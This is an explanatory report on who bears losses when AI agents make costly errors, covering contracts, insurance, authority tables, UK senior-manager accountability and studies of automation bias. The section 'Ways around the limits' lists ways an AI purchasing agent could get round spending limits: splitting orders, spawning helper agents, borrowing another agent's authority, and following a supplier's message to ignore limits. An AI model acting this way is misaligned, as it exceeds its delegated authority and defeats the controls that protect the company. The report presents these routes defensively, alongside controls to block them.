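The indemnity is useful because patent and copyright claims made up about 23% of AI-related lawsuits in a study by the insurance broker Gallagher, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). But the food manufacturer's complaint about a slow machine is not an intellectual property claim. In return, OpenAI's customers indemnify it against claims about the applications they build. If the manufacturer sued OpenAI over the quotation, the seller might have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages.

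Anthropic requires its customers to warn their own users not to rely on factual statements in outputs without checking them. A seller that follows this rule and quotes 120 cartons a minute must also warn the buyer to check that figure before relying on it. The warning might help the seller against a claim for careless misstatement, because the buyer would find it harder to show that it reasonably relied on the figure. It would help much less if the contract promised that speed.

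An audit right lets one company inspect another's records or systems. OpenAI offers something narrower, which is a copy of its latest independent audit reports once a year. These reports cover security, so they would not show where the 120 came from.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) include separate rules for its agents. Customers must provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences" and are "responsible for transactions made on your behalf". ConductAtlas' *Provision record* dates these rules to 30 September 2026. The rules call for customers to set limits and review what the agent does, but do not require a person to approve each purchase.

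Such terms make commercial sense. A model provider may earn a few cents from a quotation, but it would have to charge $4,000 to cover a 2% chance of a $200,000 loss, and it knows nothing about the cartons. But only the provider can reduce the risk of invented figures for all customers at once, and a cap weakens its legal incentive to do so, as Shavell's theory predicts. Competition still gives it an incentive, because sellers can switch to a more accurate model.

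### How caps add up

Suppose the seller rents its quotation software from a small software firm for $12,000 a year, and that firm pays a model provider $3,000 a year. Each supplier caps its liability at one year's fees. The machine's failure causes a loss of $200,000, and each party recovers as much as the caps allow.

| Who bears the loss | No cap in the sale contract | Seller's liability capped at $30,000 |
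| --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturer | $0 | $170,000 |
| Seller | $188,000 | $18,000 |
| Software firm | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Model provider | $3,000 | $3,000 |

The manufacturer and the seller, the two deployers, together bear $188,000 in both columns. The cap in the sale contract only moves the loss from one to the other.

This is also optimistic, because the seller must show that the software firm broke a promise to recover anything, which is difficult if the software came "as is". If the seller can't show this, the deployers bear the whole $200,000. A software firm with hundreds of customers would have a higher cap because it would pay the model provider more, but it would face the same disclaimer. A contract also cannot remove some kinds of liability, such as liability under the EU directive to people injured by a defective product.

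The manufacturer probably has more bargaining power with the seller than the seller has with OpenAI. It could ask for several things before it signs:

- a promise of 120 cartons a minute for a stated carton size, tested on site
- a duty to keep the quotation log and the original speed test, and to hand them over within five days of a complaint
- a cap equal to the price of the machine if it fails the speed test
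- the right to hold back $40,000 until the machine passes.

At a 2% risk of failure, raising the cap from $30,000 to $200,000 adds $3,400 to the seller's average loss, so the seller will probably want a higher price. Holding back part of the price may be the most useful of the four. If the machine is slow, the manufacturer still has the $40,000 it held back, and the seller has to decide whether that money is worth a lawsuit.

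### Insurance the companies may already have

Many businesses bought their liability insurance before AI was a common concern. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that traditional policies may cover AI risks because they do not explicitly exclude them. Insurers call this "silent" cover. The law firm Fenwick compares it to the early years of cyber risk, when ordinary policies could unintentionally cover hacking until insurers wrote exclusions and sold separate cyber policies.

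Which policy might pay depends on the kind of harm. General liability insurance covers injuries, property damage and claims such as defamation, but usually not losses from a machine that is merely slow. For those, the seller would need errors and omissions insurance, which covers financial losses caused by mistakes in professional work. These policies often exclude guarantees of performance, so a seller that promised 120 in writing may not be covered for breaking that promise, even if it is covered for carelessness.

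In January 2026, the data company Verisk began offering US insurers three optional standard exclusions for generative AI. One removes injury, property damage and defamation-type harms from general liability cover, another removes only the defamation-type harms, and the third removes injury and property damage from the separate cover for products and completed work. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* gives Verisk's definition, which includes any model "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". The seller's quotation system would almost certainly meet that definition.

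These exclusions make little difference in the case of the slow machine. They would matter if the seller's AI system wrote installation instructions that left out a safety guard and the machine then crushed a worker's hand. The seller's ordinary policy might have covered that injury in 2025 and might exclude it in 2026.

An exclusion from the insurer Berkley could affect the slow machine too. It applies to errors and omissions insurance, and to the policies that protect directors and officers when someone sues them over how they ran a company. It excludes the use of AI by "any person or entity", the customer's own AI procedures, and a failure to notice that somebody else used AI. A company could therefore name an executive as the answerable person for its buying agent, then renew a policy that leaves the executive uninsured for that job.

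It is unclear how common these exclusions have become. Testudo, a start-up that planned to sell AI cover and so stood to gain from the exclusions, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt Verisk's wording immediately. In July 2026, Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions at Verisk, did not know how many insurers were using them. McMullin expected rapid adoption, though she thought some insurers would hold back to avoid losing customers, or would cover AI for a higher premium. There was still no leading court case on what the exclusions mean.

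### Policies written for AI

New policies are meant to fill the gap. *ISO Makes AI Excludable*, an insurance newsletter, predicts that AI risks will move out of general liability and into cyber, technology and standalone AI policies. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, and Armilla, which arranges cover through the Lloyd's of London market, both offer insurance for generative AI, according to Big "I".

The details of Testudo's planned policy show what might trigger a payment:

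- financial loss to somebody else from errors or misstatements in AI outputs
- defamation or infringement of intellectual property
- injury or property damage caused by relying on an output
- accidental disclosure of protected information.

The financial loss trigger is the closest match for the wrong speed quotation. The policy is "claims-made", meaning it must be in force when the claim arrives. If the seller quotes a speed of 120 in March, cancels the policy in June and receives the manufacturer's claim in July, it may have no cover.

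Testudo aimed its policy at companies that use other firms' AI, such as customer service chatbots, and planned to exclude AI developers. It promised to avoid "invasive, time-consuming audits." Big "I" does not list human approval as a requirement of Testudo's policy, and it gives no coverage limits for any of these policies.

Some liability policies count legal costs towards the policy limit. If the seller has such a policy with a $100,000 limit and spends $40,000 on lawyers, only $60,000 is left to cover the manufacturer's $200,000 loss.

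### What a check does to the premium

Suppose the seller insures against the full $200,000 loss, and the chance of failure is 2%. The insurer would pay out $4,000 on average. If it adds a 30% loading to cover its expenses and profit, the premium is $5,200.

If the seller pays an engineer $500 to test the machine with the buyer's cartons, and this halves the risk, the premium falls to $2,600. The seller then pays $3,100 in total.

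| What the seller buys | Premium or average loss | Cost of checks | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insurance only | $5,200 | $0 | $5,200 |
| Insurance and a human check | $2,600 | $500 | $3,100 |
| Insurance and an automated check | $2,600 | $5 | $2,605 |
| Insurance and both checks | $1,300 | $505 | $1,805 |
| A human check without insurance | $2,000 | $500 | $2,500 |

So insurance can make checking more worthwhile instead of replacing it. The test saves the seller $2,000 in average losses without insurance, but $2,600 in premiums with it, because the loading shrinks along with the average losses.

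The row with both checks applies only if the software and the engineer catch different mistakes. In that case, the engineer's check saves another $1,300 and costs $500. If the engineer catches only mistakes the software has already caught, the $500 is wasted.

A seller that only tests the machine pays $600 less on average than one that also buys insurance, but it still has a 1% chance of losing $200,000. A company that sells 1,000 machines a year can expect about ten failures and budget for them, but one that sells five probably needs the insurance.

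All of this depends on the insurer learning of the test and lowering the premium, which is the weakness of a policy without audits. One remedy is to make the seller pay the first $60,000 of any loss. The test then saves the seller 1% of $60,000, or $600, so it is worth running even if the insurer never learns of it.

An insurer could also make human approval a condition of cover, for example on quotations above $100,000. It should be careful about giving a discount for this, because a hurried approval is unlikely to halve the risk. A seller that forgets one approval may also lose its cover when it needs to claim.

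### Deloitte's refund

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The department wanted independent assurance that the system worked as intended, so it was paying Deloitte to answer for its findings as well as to write a report.

The report cited books and articles that did not exist. According to Fortune (2025), it also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, an academic at Sydney University, noticed the problems and alerted the media.

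In a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte said that its team had used AI tools to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. It said staff had reviewed the results and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, however, a letter of apology from the chief executive of Deloitte (2025) said that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

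Correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) shows that in September 2025 the department demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11. It did so because that payment had depended on a report of professional quality and because Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. Deloitte repaid the money, as CFO Dive reported. The refund, about 22% of the fee, was based on the payment schedule, and nobody seems to have worked out what the errors had cost the department.

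In the same letter, the employment department asked not only for money but also for a corrected report, with a public statement of how Deloitte had checked the references. It also asked Deloitte to correct its claim to the finance department that it had disclosed the cause of the errors, since nobody had told the employment department that AI had caused them.

Deloitte faced further consequences after the refund. On 9 October, the Australian Greens complained that it had yet to apologise (*Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, 2025), and the chief executive apologised on 14 October. By December, the partner responsible for the report was leaving after Deloitte had signalled disciplinary action, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse*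 (2025) reported that the finance department was also reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers. Losing that place could cost the firm far more than the A$98,000 refund.

The Department of Finance later changed its standard contracts for consultants. According to an email from the department, a supplier may now use only AI systems that the client has approved, and must check their outputs and keep detailed records. These rules would help a client find out what happened.

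A year later, Western Australia asked Deloitte for a quick refund on another report, which had cost A$166,000 and examined a merger of three universities. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how the report again cited sources that did not exist. It also gave the total of two costs as A$399 million when they added up to A$659 million. This time Deloitte had disclosed in the report that it used AI. Two bad reports are little evidence of how often a firm of Deloitte's size makes such mistakes, but a refund and the departure of a partner evidently did not prevent another one.

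### Which reasons for wanting a person money can satisfy

Most of a seller's incentive to take care can be financial, whether it bears losses itself or pays an insurance premium that depends on the checks it carries out. Insurance can also cover losses that a seller could not otherwise pay. A business with $1,000 in the bank can hold a $200,000 policy, although it may struggle to get one.

A high insurance premium, like a high price for a guarantee, can be a sign to the buyer that an order is unusually risky. If an insurer usually charges $2,600 to cover a machine of this type but wants $13,000 for this order, it apparently thinks the risk is 5% instead of 1%. The manufacturer should then ask about its cartons.

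A purchasing manager whose boss asks why they bought the machine can reasonably point to a guarantee and an insurance certificate. That answer is better if the guarantee and insurance cover lost production, since that is probably what the boss is angry about.

Money seems a poor substitute for an explanation. Deloitte's client wanted to know what had happened and to have the public record corrected, and politicians wanted an apology. But the client was a government department, which has to answer to parliament, whereas a food manufacturer might lose interest in explanations once it had been paid. Deloitte also returned less than a quarter of its fee, so the case does not show how people would have reacted to a full refund.

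Money helps least with exceptions, and an insurance policy may even get in the way. Liability insurers commonly forbid customers to admit fault or agree to a settlement without their permission. Even if the seller's head of sales has the authority to lend the manufacturer a second machine, the seller might have to ask its insurer first. The manufacturer would benefit from checking this before it signs the contract.

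## How firms set authority limits and name a responsible person

Refunds and insurance help only after a bad purchase. To prevent one, the manufacturer needs rules on who may commit its money. Most large companies already have such rules for employees in a delegation-of-authority table. The board lets the chief executive spend up to a certain sum, the chief executive delegates some of that authority to managers, and the table lists what each jobholder may approve. The same table can include an entry for an AI agent.

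### What the manufacturer's agent may do

This is how the table might look for the company that bought the packaging machine.

| Decision | Agent alone | One approval | Two approvals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat order from an existing supplier | Up to $2,000 | Up to $50,000 | Above $50,000 |
| New machinery | Collect quotations and negotiate | Up to $50,000 | Above $50,000 |
| Contract terms | Accept the manufacturer's standard terms | Accept minor changes | Accept a liability cap below the price |
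| New supplier or new bank details | Propose only | Never enough | Always |

Under these rules, the agent could have negotiated the price of the machine down to $200,000 but could not have ordered it. The plant engineer and the finance director would both have had to approve the purchase. The second approval is most useful if the two people check different things, so the engineer should confirm the carton size while the finance director checks the price and the liability cap. Requiring both approvals also lets the engineer block the purchase without having the authority to make it.

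The last row is an example of separation of duties, which means that nobody controls every step of a payment. An employee who could add a supplier, place an order and pay the invoice could invent a supplier and pay themselves. With an AI agent, the more likely fraud is that someone poses as a real supplier and emails new bank details. A person who phones the supplier on a number already on file will usually catch this. Before paying, the accounts department should also compare the invoice with the order and the delivery record.

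The manufacturer's bank keeps and enforces its own list of signatories, the people who may release money from the account. But a seller that has never seen the manufacturer's table may be able to hold the manufacturer to an order above the agent's limit. The limit therefore belongs in the ordering system, which can reject such an order. If the limit appears only in the agent's instructions, the agent may misread it, or a supplier's message may lead the agent to ignore it.

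Finally, the company needs a log that the agent cannot edit. Each entry should record the mandate in force, the supplier's offer and exactly what the finance director saw on the screen when approving it. An entry that reads only "approved, finance director, 14:02" is of little use in a dispute over carton sizes.

### Ways around the limits

An agent with a spending limit of $2,000 per order can still spend $200,000 by placing 100 orders. Employees sometimes split orders deliberately to avoid paperwork, and an AI agent might do it without anyone intending it to. If it is told to work quickly and each approval takes two days, it may buy the frame, the feeder and the control panel separately because that is faster.

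| Way around the limit | Example | Rule that would stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Splitting an order | 100 orders of $2,000 | Cap the 30-day total for each supplier |
| Spreading it over suppliers | $10,000 from each of 20 suppliers | Cap the total for each project |
| Paying by the month | $1,900 a month for five years, or $114,000 | Count the whole commitment |
| Creating helper agents | 100 helpers with $2,000 each | Make all helpers share one budget |
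| Borrowing authority | Asking a maintenance agent with a $50,000 limit to order "spare parts" | Apply the lower limit of the two agents |

With a 30-day cap of $10,000 per supplier, the ordering system would stop the split purchase after five orders. The system also has to reserve the money before each order goes out. Otherwise, two agents can check the budget at the same moment, when $2,000 is left, and spend $4,000 between them.

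The last example in the table is a version of the confused deputy problem in computer science, in which a program with little authority gets one with more authority to act for it. The maintenance agent stays within its own limit and cannot tell that the parts add up to a new machine unless the request includes the original instruction.

Chains of agents can undermine separation of duties too. A company might have one agent choose the supplier and another approve the choice, and its log would show two steps. But if both agents run on the same model and read the same data sheet, they will probably both accept a wrong speed listed there. The second agent is a better check if it uses other evidence, such as the seller's test results, and if the first agent cannot send it instructions.

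These rules determine what an agent can do, but someone still has to set the limits and raise them when the business changes. An ordinary manufacturer can choose that person itself and may never record who it is.

### The people UK financial firms have to name

UK financial firms have less choice because, under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR), people need a regulator's approval before they take certain senior jobs. The regime began with banks in 2016 and reached most other financial firms by the end of 2019. Parliament created it after the financial crisis, when senior bankers could often say that a particular failure was someone else's responsibility.

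Two regulators run the regime. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees whether banks and insurers are financially sound. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which records in advance what that person is accountable for. Many firms also keep a map showing how the responsibilities fit together. Firms themselves must certify a larger group of employees who could cause serious harm in their jobs.

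The regime has no senior role specifically for AI, and the regulators have told Parliament that they don't think it needs one. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall on heads of operations, who usually run a firm's technology, and heads of risk. But it thinks a manager in charge of insurance claims, for instance, could not escape responsibility for a claims system by pointing to those two colleagues. Three people might therefore be responsible for one AI system, and the firm has to work out in advance who is responsible for what.

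To punish a senior manager for a firm's failure, the regulator has to prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the part of the business where this happened, and that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent or stop the breach. An earlier version of the law would have made managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but Parliament dropped that requirement in 2016. Whether a manager's steps were reasonable depends on what someone in that position could reasonably have done with the information they had or should have had. A manager may delegate a task but has to choose a suitable person and monitor the work.

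The regulators can publicly censure a manager, impose a fine, suspend their approval for up to two years, or ban them from the industry. The FCA's starting figure for a fine is normally between 0% and 40% of the manager's income from the job, depending on how serious the breach was. For someone earning £300,000, a breach in the middle of the scale gives a starting figure of £60,000, or £42,000 with the 30% discount for settling early. FCA rules ban firms from paying the fine and ban insurance against it. A senior manager at a bank who takes a reckless decision that causes the bank to fail can also go to prison for up to seven years.

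The case most relevant to AI involved ordinary software at the British bank TSB. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system run by a sister company, and many customers could not use their accounts properly. The regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023, the PRA fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not made sure that the bank properly checked whether the sister company could manage its own suppliers. A manager who buys an AI system from a provider that rents its model from another company is in a similar position.

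There have been few such fines, so it is hard to tell how much the regime has changed behaviour. When the PRA evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms surveyed said it had a positive effect. But they were answering their own regulator, and firms may have improved for other reasons in the decade after the crisis.

### A year of guidance on AI

On 20 January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee reported that the regulators were not doing enough about the risks of AI in finance. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance senior managers need before using an AI system. A week later, lawyers were urging the FCA to close gaps that could leave managers liable for AI failings (Davidson, 2026, *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers*).

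The FCA has said it does not plan extra rules for AI and will rely on existing ones, including SM&CR. According to WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), the FCA's view is that AI does not reduce senior managers' accountability, even when a firm outsources the system. The FCA therefore holds managers responsible for AI without specifying what they must do to meet that responsibility.

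The FCA also launched the Mills Review, which examined AI in retail finance up to 2030 and beyond and reported in July. Freshfields (2026) describes the review's central idea as a shift from AI that helps people act to AI that acts for them. The review nevertheless found the existing framework sound, including the senior managers regime, and proposed no special rulebook. In *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*, Slaughter and May considers the framework broadly adequate for now, but asks what happens when a human is no longer in the loop.

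On 19 October, the FCA published the guidance that the committee had asked for. *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's supervision and its work with firms testing AI. It covers the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and resilience, and firms can expect closer scrutiny, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). It also warns about overreliance on AI providers, as reported in O’Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers* (2026).

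David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought the findings shed little light on what the FCA expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). Other lawyers expected the FCA to start punishing firms after it found failings at more than 200 of them, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*. If both views are right, managers could face penalties under a standard they still find unclear.

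The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, is more specific about agents. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the FCA repeats that senior managers remain responsible, and expects firms to show that they understand a system's autonomy and risks, and which controls would work in real time and under stress. When a customer's own agent contacts a firm, the firm should work out what the customer has allowed the agent to do. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the regulator also wants agents to have clear limits.

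Understanding the system may be the hardest of these demands. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 84% of firms had someone accountable for their approach to AI, but 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used. Latham & Watkins' *Regulators Publish Third UK Financial Services Artificial Intelligence Survey* also highlighted this lack of understanding. Two years later, firms may understand their systems better, but the systems have also become more complicated.

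### What would count as reasonable steps?

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes a hypothetical manager who approves an AI system that did well in a pilot, after hearing that it will sometimes fail in unexpected ways. The system cuts the average wait for a decision from a month to two days. Customers get the same result as before in 95% of cases, but in the other 5% the system fails badly and seriously harms them. Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally to blame but considers the point open to dispute.

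Much would probably depend on what the manager did after the launch. If the system decides 2,000 cases a week, it harms 100 customers a week. A manager who has staff check 100 random cases every Friday will find about five serious failures in the first week and can switch the system off. If the manager waits for a quarterly report instead, the system will harm about 1,300 customers by then. Both managers approved the same system on the same evidence, but only the first can give the regulator a good answer about reasonable steps.

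The lawyers' complaint therefore seems only partly justified. The FCA could not sensibly publish an acceptable error rate for every product, and Addleshaw Goddard itself thinks past cases about computer systems provide part of the answer, which is to test the system, understand what it depends on, and monitor it. But the FCA could say how it would treat the manager in this example. The industry body TheCityUK reports in its submission, *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, that some of its members wanted examples of this kind. Others wanted clarification only where there was evidence of a problem, perhaps because examples can come to be treated as rules.

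No senior manager can check everything that many AI agents do. PA Consulting's *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far* suggests that a firm should name one executive to run AI controls across the business, including testing, monitoring and an inventory of systems. It also warns firms against using AI to justify shifting accountability to their technology teams. Both recommendations seem sensible, because a central team is better placed to notice that five departments rely on the same model, while the head of claims decides what a good claims decision looks like. However, naming another responsible person adds someone who might assume that a colleague is doing the checking.

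### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stock markets have dealt with fast, automated decisions for much longer. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the biggest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, set out what had happened in an order the following year:

1. Knight was installing new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, and a technician missed one of them.
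2. The eighth server still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched that code on.
3. When the market opened, the old code kept sending orders because it could not tell that it had already bought or sold enough. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.
4. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the other seven servers, which made those servers run the old code too.

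Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The account that collected these trades had a $2 million limit. The positions reached more than 3,000 times that limit because Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order.

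The SEC's market-access rule, adopted in 2010, was already meant to prevent this kind of accident. It requires brokers to have controls that block orders above preset financial limits, and requires the chief executive to certify every year that the controls comply. The SEC found that Knight's controls were inadequate. It also found Knight's 2012 certificate defective, because the certificate described the firm's processes without certifying that the controls met the rule. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, and the SEC charged no individual.

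The certificates may have led other chief executives to ask better questions, so one disaster doesn't prove them useless. But a working limit would have protected Knight whatever its chief executive had signed. Similarly, the manufacturer's table will not stop a $200,000 order unless somebody connects it to the ordering system.

Regulators' rules also cover people below the chief executive who build or oversee the software. Since January 2017, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, FINRA, has required people who are primarily responsible for designing or significantly changing a trading algorithm, and those who supervise this work day to day, to pass an exam and register as securities traders. The UK's certification rules cover people who approve a trading algorithm for use or monitor whether it complies with the rules. These people are much closer to the decision than a chief executive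 is. At the manufacturer, their nearest equivalent would be whoever writes the agent's mandate and connects the agent to the ordering system.

### Did signing the accounts make executives more honest?

The best evidence on personal certification comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must certify its financial reports and take responsibility for its internal controls. Under section 906, an executive who wilfully certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $5 million and up to 20 years in prison.

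Shortly before the act, the SEC ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear to their accounts, which gave researchers a natural test. If the oaths gave investors new information, share prices should have moved when executives swore them. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found no such effect, possibly because investors already knew which companies to distrust. Hirtle (2006), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, found share price gains for banks, whose accounts are unusually hard for outsiders to judge. This fits the idea that a signature is most informative when the buyer cannot check the product.

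Share prices reflect what investors learned, not whether executives behaved better. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) examined behaviour more directly in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*. Companies can flatter their profits through accounting choices, such as optimistic estimates of which customers will pay, or through real decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The first method grew more common until 2002, then declined while the second increased.

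So the act probably changed how executives behaved, but some seem to have switched to methods that were harder to call false. No one can say how much of the change came from the signatures, because the act also brought in stricter audits and checks on internal controls at about the same time, and the scandals had frightened many companies.

A signature also does not prove what the signer knew. Richard Scrushy, the former head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried for false certification under the act. Several of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to their part in a huge accounting fraud. Scrushy said they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. An executive who certifies an AI system could make a similar defence more easily, because few people would expect an executive to have read its logs.

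### Singapore begins with the agent's limits

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and applies to any industry. A firm that follows it first limits what an agent can do by restricting its tools, data and freedom to act. The firm then divides responsibility among its managers, product teams, security staff and users, and agrees with its suppliers on what they will be responsible for.

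The framework recommends human approval at certain checkpoints, including before irreversible actions such as making a payment or permanently deleting data. It also directs firms to check whether approvers are still paying attention, which an authority table alone cannot ensure.

| | UK senior managers regime | Singapore's agentic AI framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who it covers | Financial firms | Any organisation that uses AI agents |
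| Named individuals | Required, with a regulator's approval | Left to the organisation |
| Limits on what an agent may do | Left mostly to the firm | The starting point |
| Penalty for ignoring it | Fines, suspensions and bans | None |

Singapore's framework would be more useful to the manufacturer than SM&CR for drawing up its table, because it deals with payments, tools and approval points. But the framework provides no sanction if the finance director ignores the table. The two approaches are compatible, and a UK bank could use Singapore's checklist as part of its evidence of reasonable steps.

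### The case against naming individuals

Critics of personal accountability have at least three good arguments, and the first is that it makes people too cautious. In Addleshaw Goddard's example, the AI system saves most customers four weeks of waiting. A manager who approves it might lose their career over its failures, but would never face an enforcement case for refusing it and leaving customers to wait. The Treasury Committee seems to have received evidence that worries about personal liability were already discouraging some uses of AI.

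*Sarbanes-Oxley and Corporate Risk-Taking* (Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter, 2010) found that US listed companies took fewer risks after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act than comparable foreign companies did. This does not prove that the caution was excessive, because some of the risks they avoided may have been foolish. Nor does it show that certification of financial reports by executives caused the caution, because certification was only one part of the act.

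Critics also worry about scapegoating. A company can name a junior buyer as responsible for its AI agent, give that person no budget for testing and no power to switch it off, and dismiss them when the agent orders the wrong machine. SM&CR offers some protection because regulators approve senior managers in advance and have to prove that a manager acted unreasonably. An employee named only in an internal table usually has neither safeguard, and would be wise to ask for written authority to stop the agent before accepting the job.

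The third argument is that good people may refuse the post. Two candidates to take charge of a bank's AI agents might each have £2 million of future earnings to lose. A careful candidate who has studied the system puts the yearly risk of a career-ending failure at 2% and wants an extra £40,000 a year to accept it. An overconfident one puts the risk at 0.2% and would accept £4,000. If the bank chooses the cheaper candidate, it will appoint the person who is less worried about its agents.

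Something like this may have happened on company boards. Linck, Netter and Yang (2009), in *The Effects and Unintended Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on the Supply and Demand for Directors*, found that after the act, directors' pay rose, their insurance became much more expensive, and fewer new directors were current executives. But more of the new directors were financial experts, so boards did not simply get worse.

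All three problems are worse when a person has to answer for everything an AI system does. The manufacturer could instead make its purchasing manager answer for a short list of tasks, such as setting the agent's limits, testing that the ordering system enforces them, reading a sample of the log each week and stopping the agent when something looks wrong. A manager who did all this would have a good defence if the agent still bought a slow machine, and a careful candidate would have less reason to turn the job down. The company would still have to pay for any remaining mistakes.

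## Whether the responsible person can control the decision

That list of tasks does not include approving every order, although this may be the most obvious job for someone accountable for an AI agent. A person who approves orders can improve the results, particularly if they know something the system does not. But people often accept a machine's mistakes and sometimes overrule it when it is right. They can also be blamed for failures they had little chance of preventing.

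### Five conditions for real control

A person controls a decision only if they have the relevant information, enough time and competence to judge it, the power to refuse, and a reason to use that power. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists similar conditions. It adds that training should include cases where the system is known to be wrong, and that overruling the system should not hurt the careers of people whose employers measure how many cases they complete.

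Here is what the conditions would mean for the plant engineer who has to approve the $200,000 packaging machine.

| Condition | What the engineer needs | How it could be missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | The carton size in the seller's speed test | The screen shows only the supplier and the price |
| Time | Perhaps half an hour | Forty other orders are waiting |
| Competence | Experience with packing machines | Someone from accounts is covering for the engineer |
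| Power to refuse | A rejection that stops the order | The agent has already accepted the terms |
| A reason to refuse | Credit for catching a bad order | A bonus for clearing orders quickly |

The slow machine could get through if any one of these five conditions is not met. If each held for 80% of orders, independently of the others, all five would hold for about 33%.

### Three hundred approvals a day

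If one employee reviews 300 of the AI agent's orders in six working hours, each order gets 72 seconds. If 1% of the orders are faulty, the employee sees three faulty orders a day. An employee who catches half of them misses an average of 1.5 a day, or about 375 in a year of 250 working days. Spending ten minutes on each order would take more than eight employees working the same hours.

The employee may still be worth paying. If they cost $300 a day and catch 1.5 faulty orders, each catch costs $200, which saves money if a faulty order wastes $1,000. But it would be unfair to discipline them for the other 375 unless a careful person could have found more in 72 seconds.

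Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes a system at the US health insurer Cigna that reportedly let doctors reject claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or six minutes for every 300 claims.

Better AI makes the reviewer's job duller. If only 0.1% of orders are faulty and the employee still catches half of those, they will approve about 2,000 orders between one catch and the next. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people get worse at such work because their attention fades and they lose skills they no longer practise. Bainbridge described much the same problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. An employee overseeing a very reliable system may therefore catch fewer than half of the faulty orders. The 2026 paper is a position paper, however, and some of its evidence about AI agents comes from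 programmers' accounts of their own work. Nobody should assume a particular catch rate without testing it.

### Does accountability make people check?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured this bias with 80 students who monitored gauges and a map in a simulated cockpit. Half of them had a computerised aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments were always right.

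Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. Students with the aid still handled more of the 100 events correctly, averaging 88.67 compared with 83.68 for those without it.

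In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that making participants accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance reduced automation bias. This is some of the most direct evidence that having to answer for a result makes people check a machine more carefully.

In a less encouraging experiment with professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable made fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. A company that puts someone's name on a form does not necessarily make that person feel accountable.

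More recent experiments with chatbots suggest that rewards help people reject wrong answers, but that people still accept many of them. Shaw and Nave gave 450 people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that sometimes produced wrong answers. Some participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. When these participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they had not just become more suspicious of all its answers.

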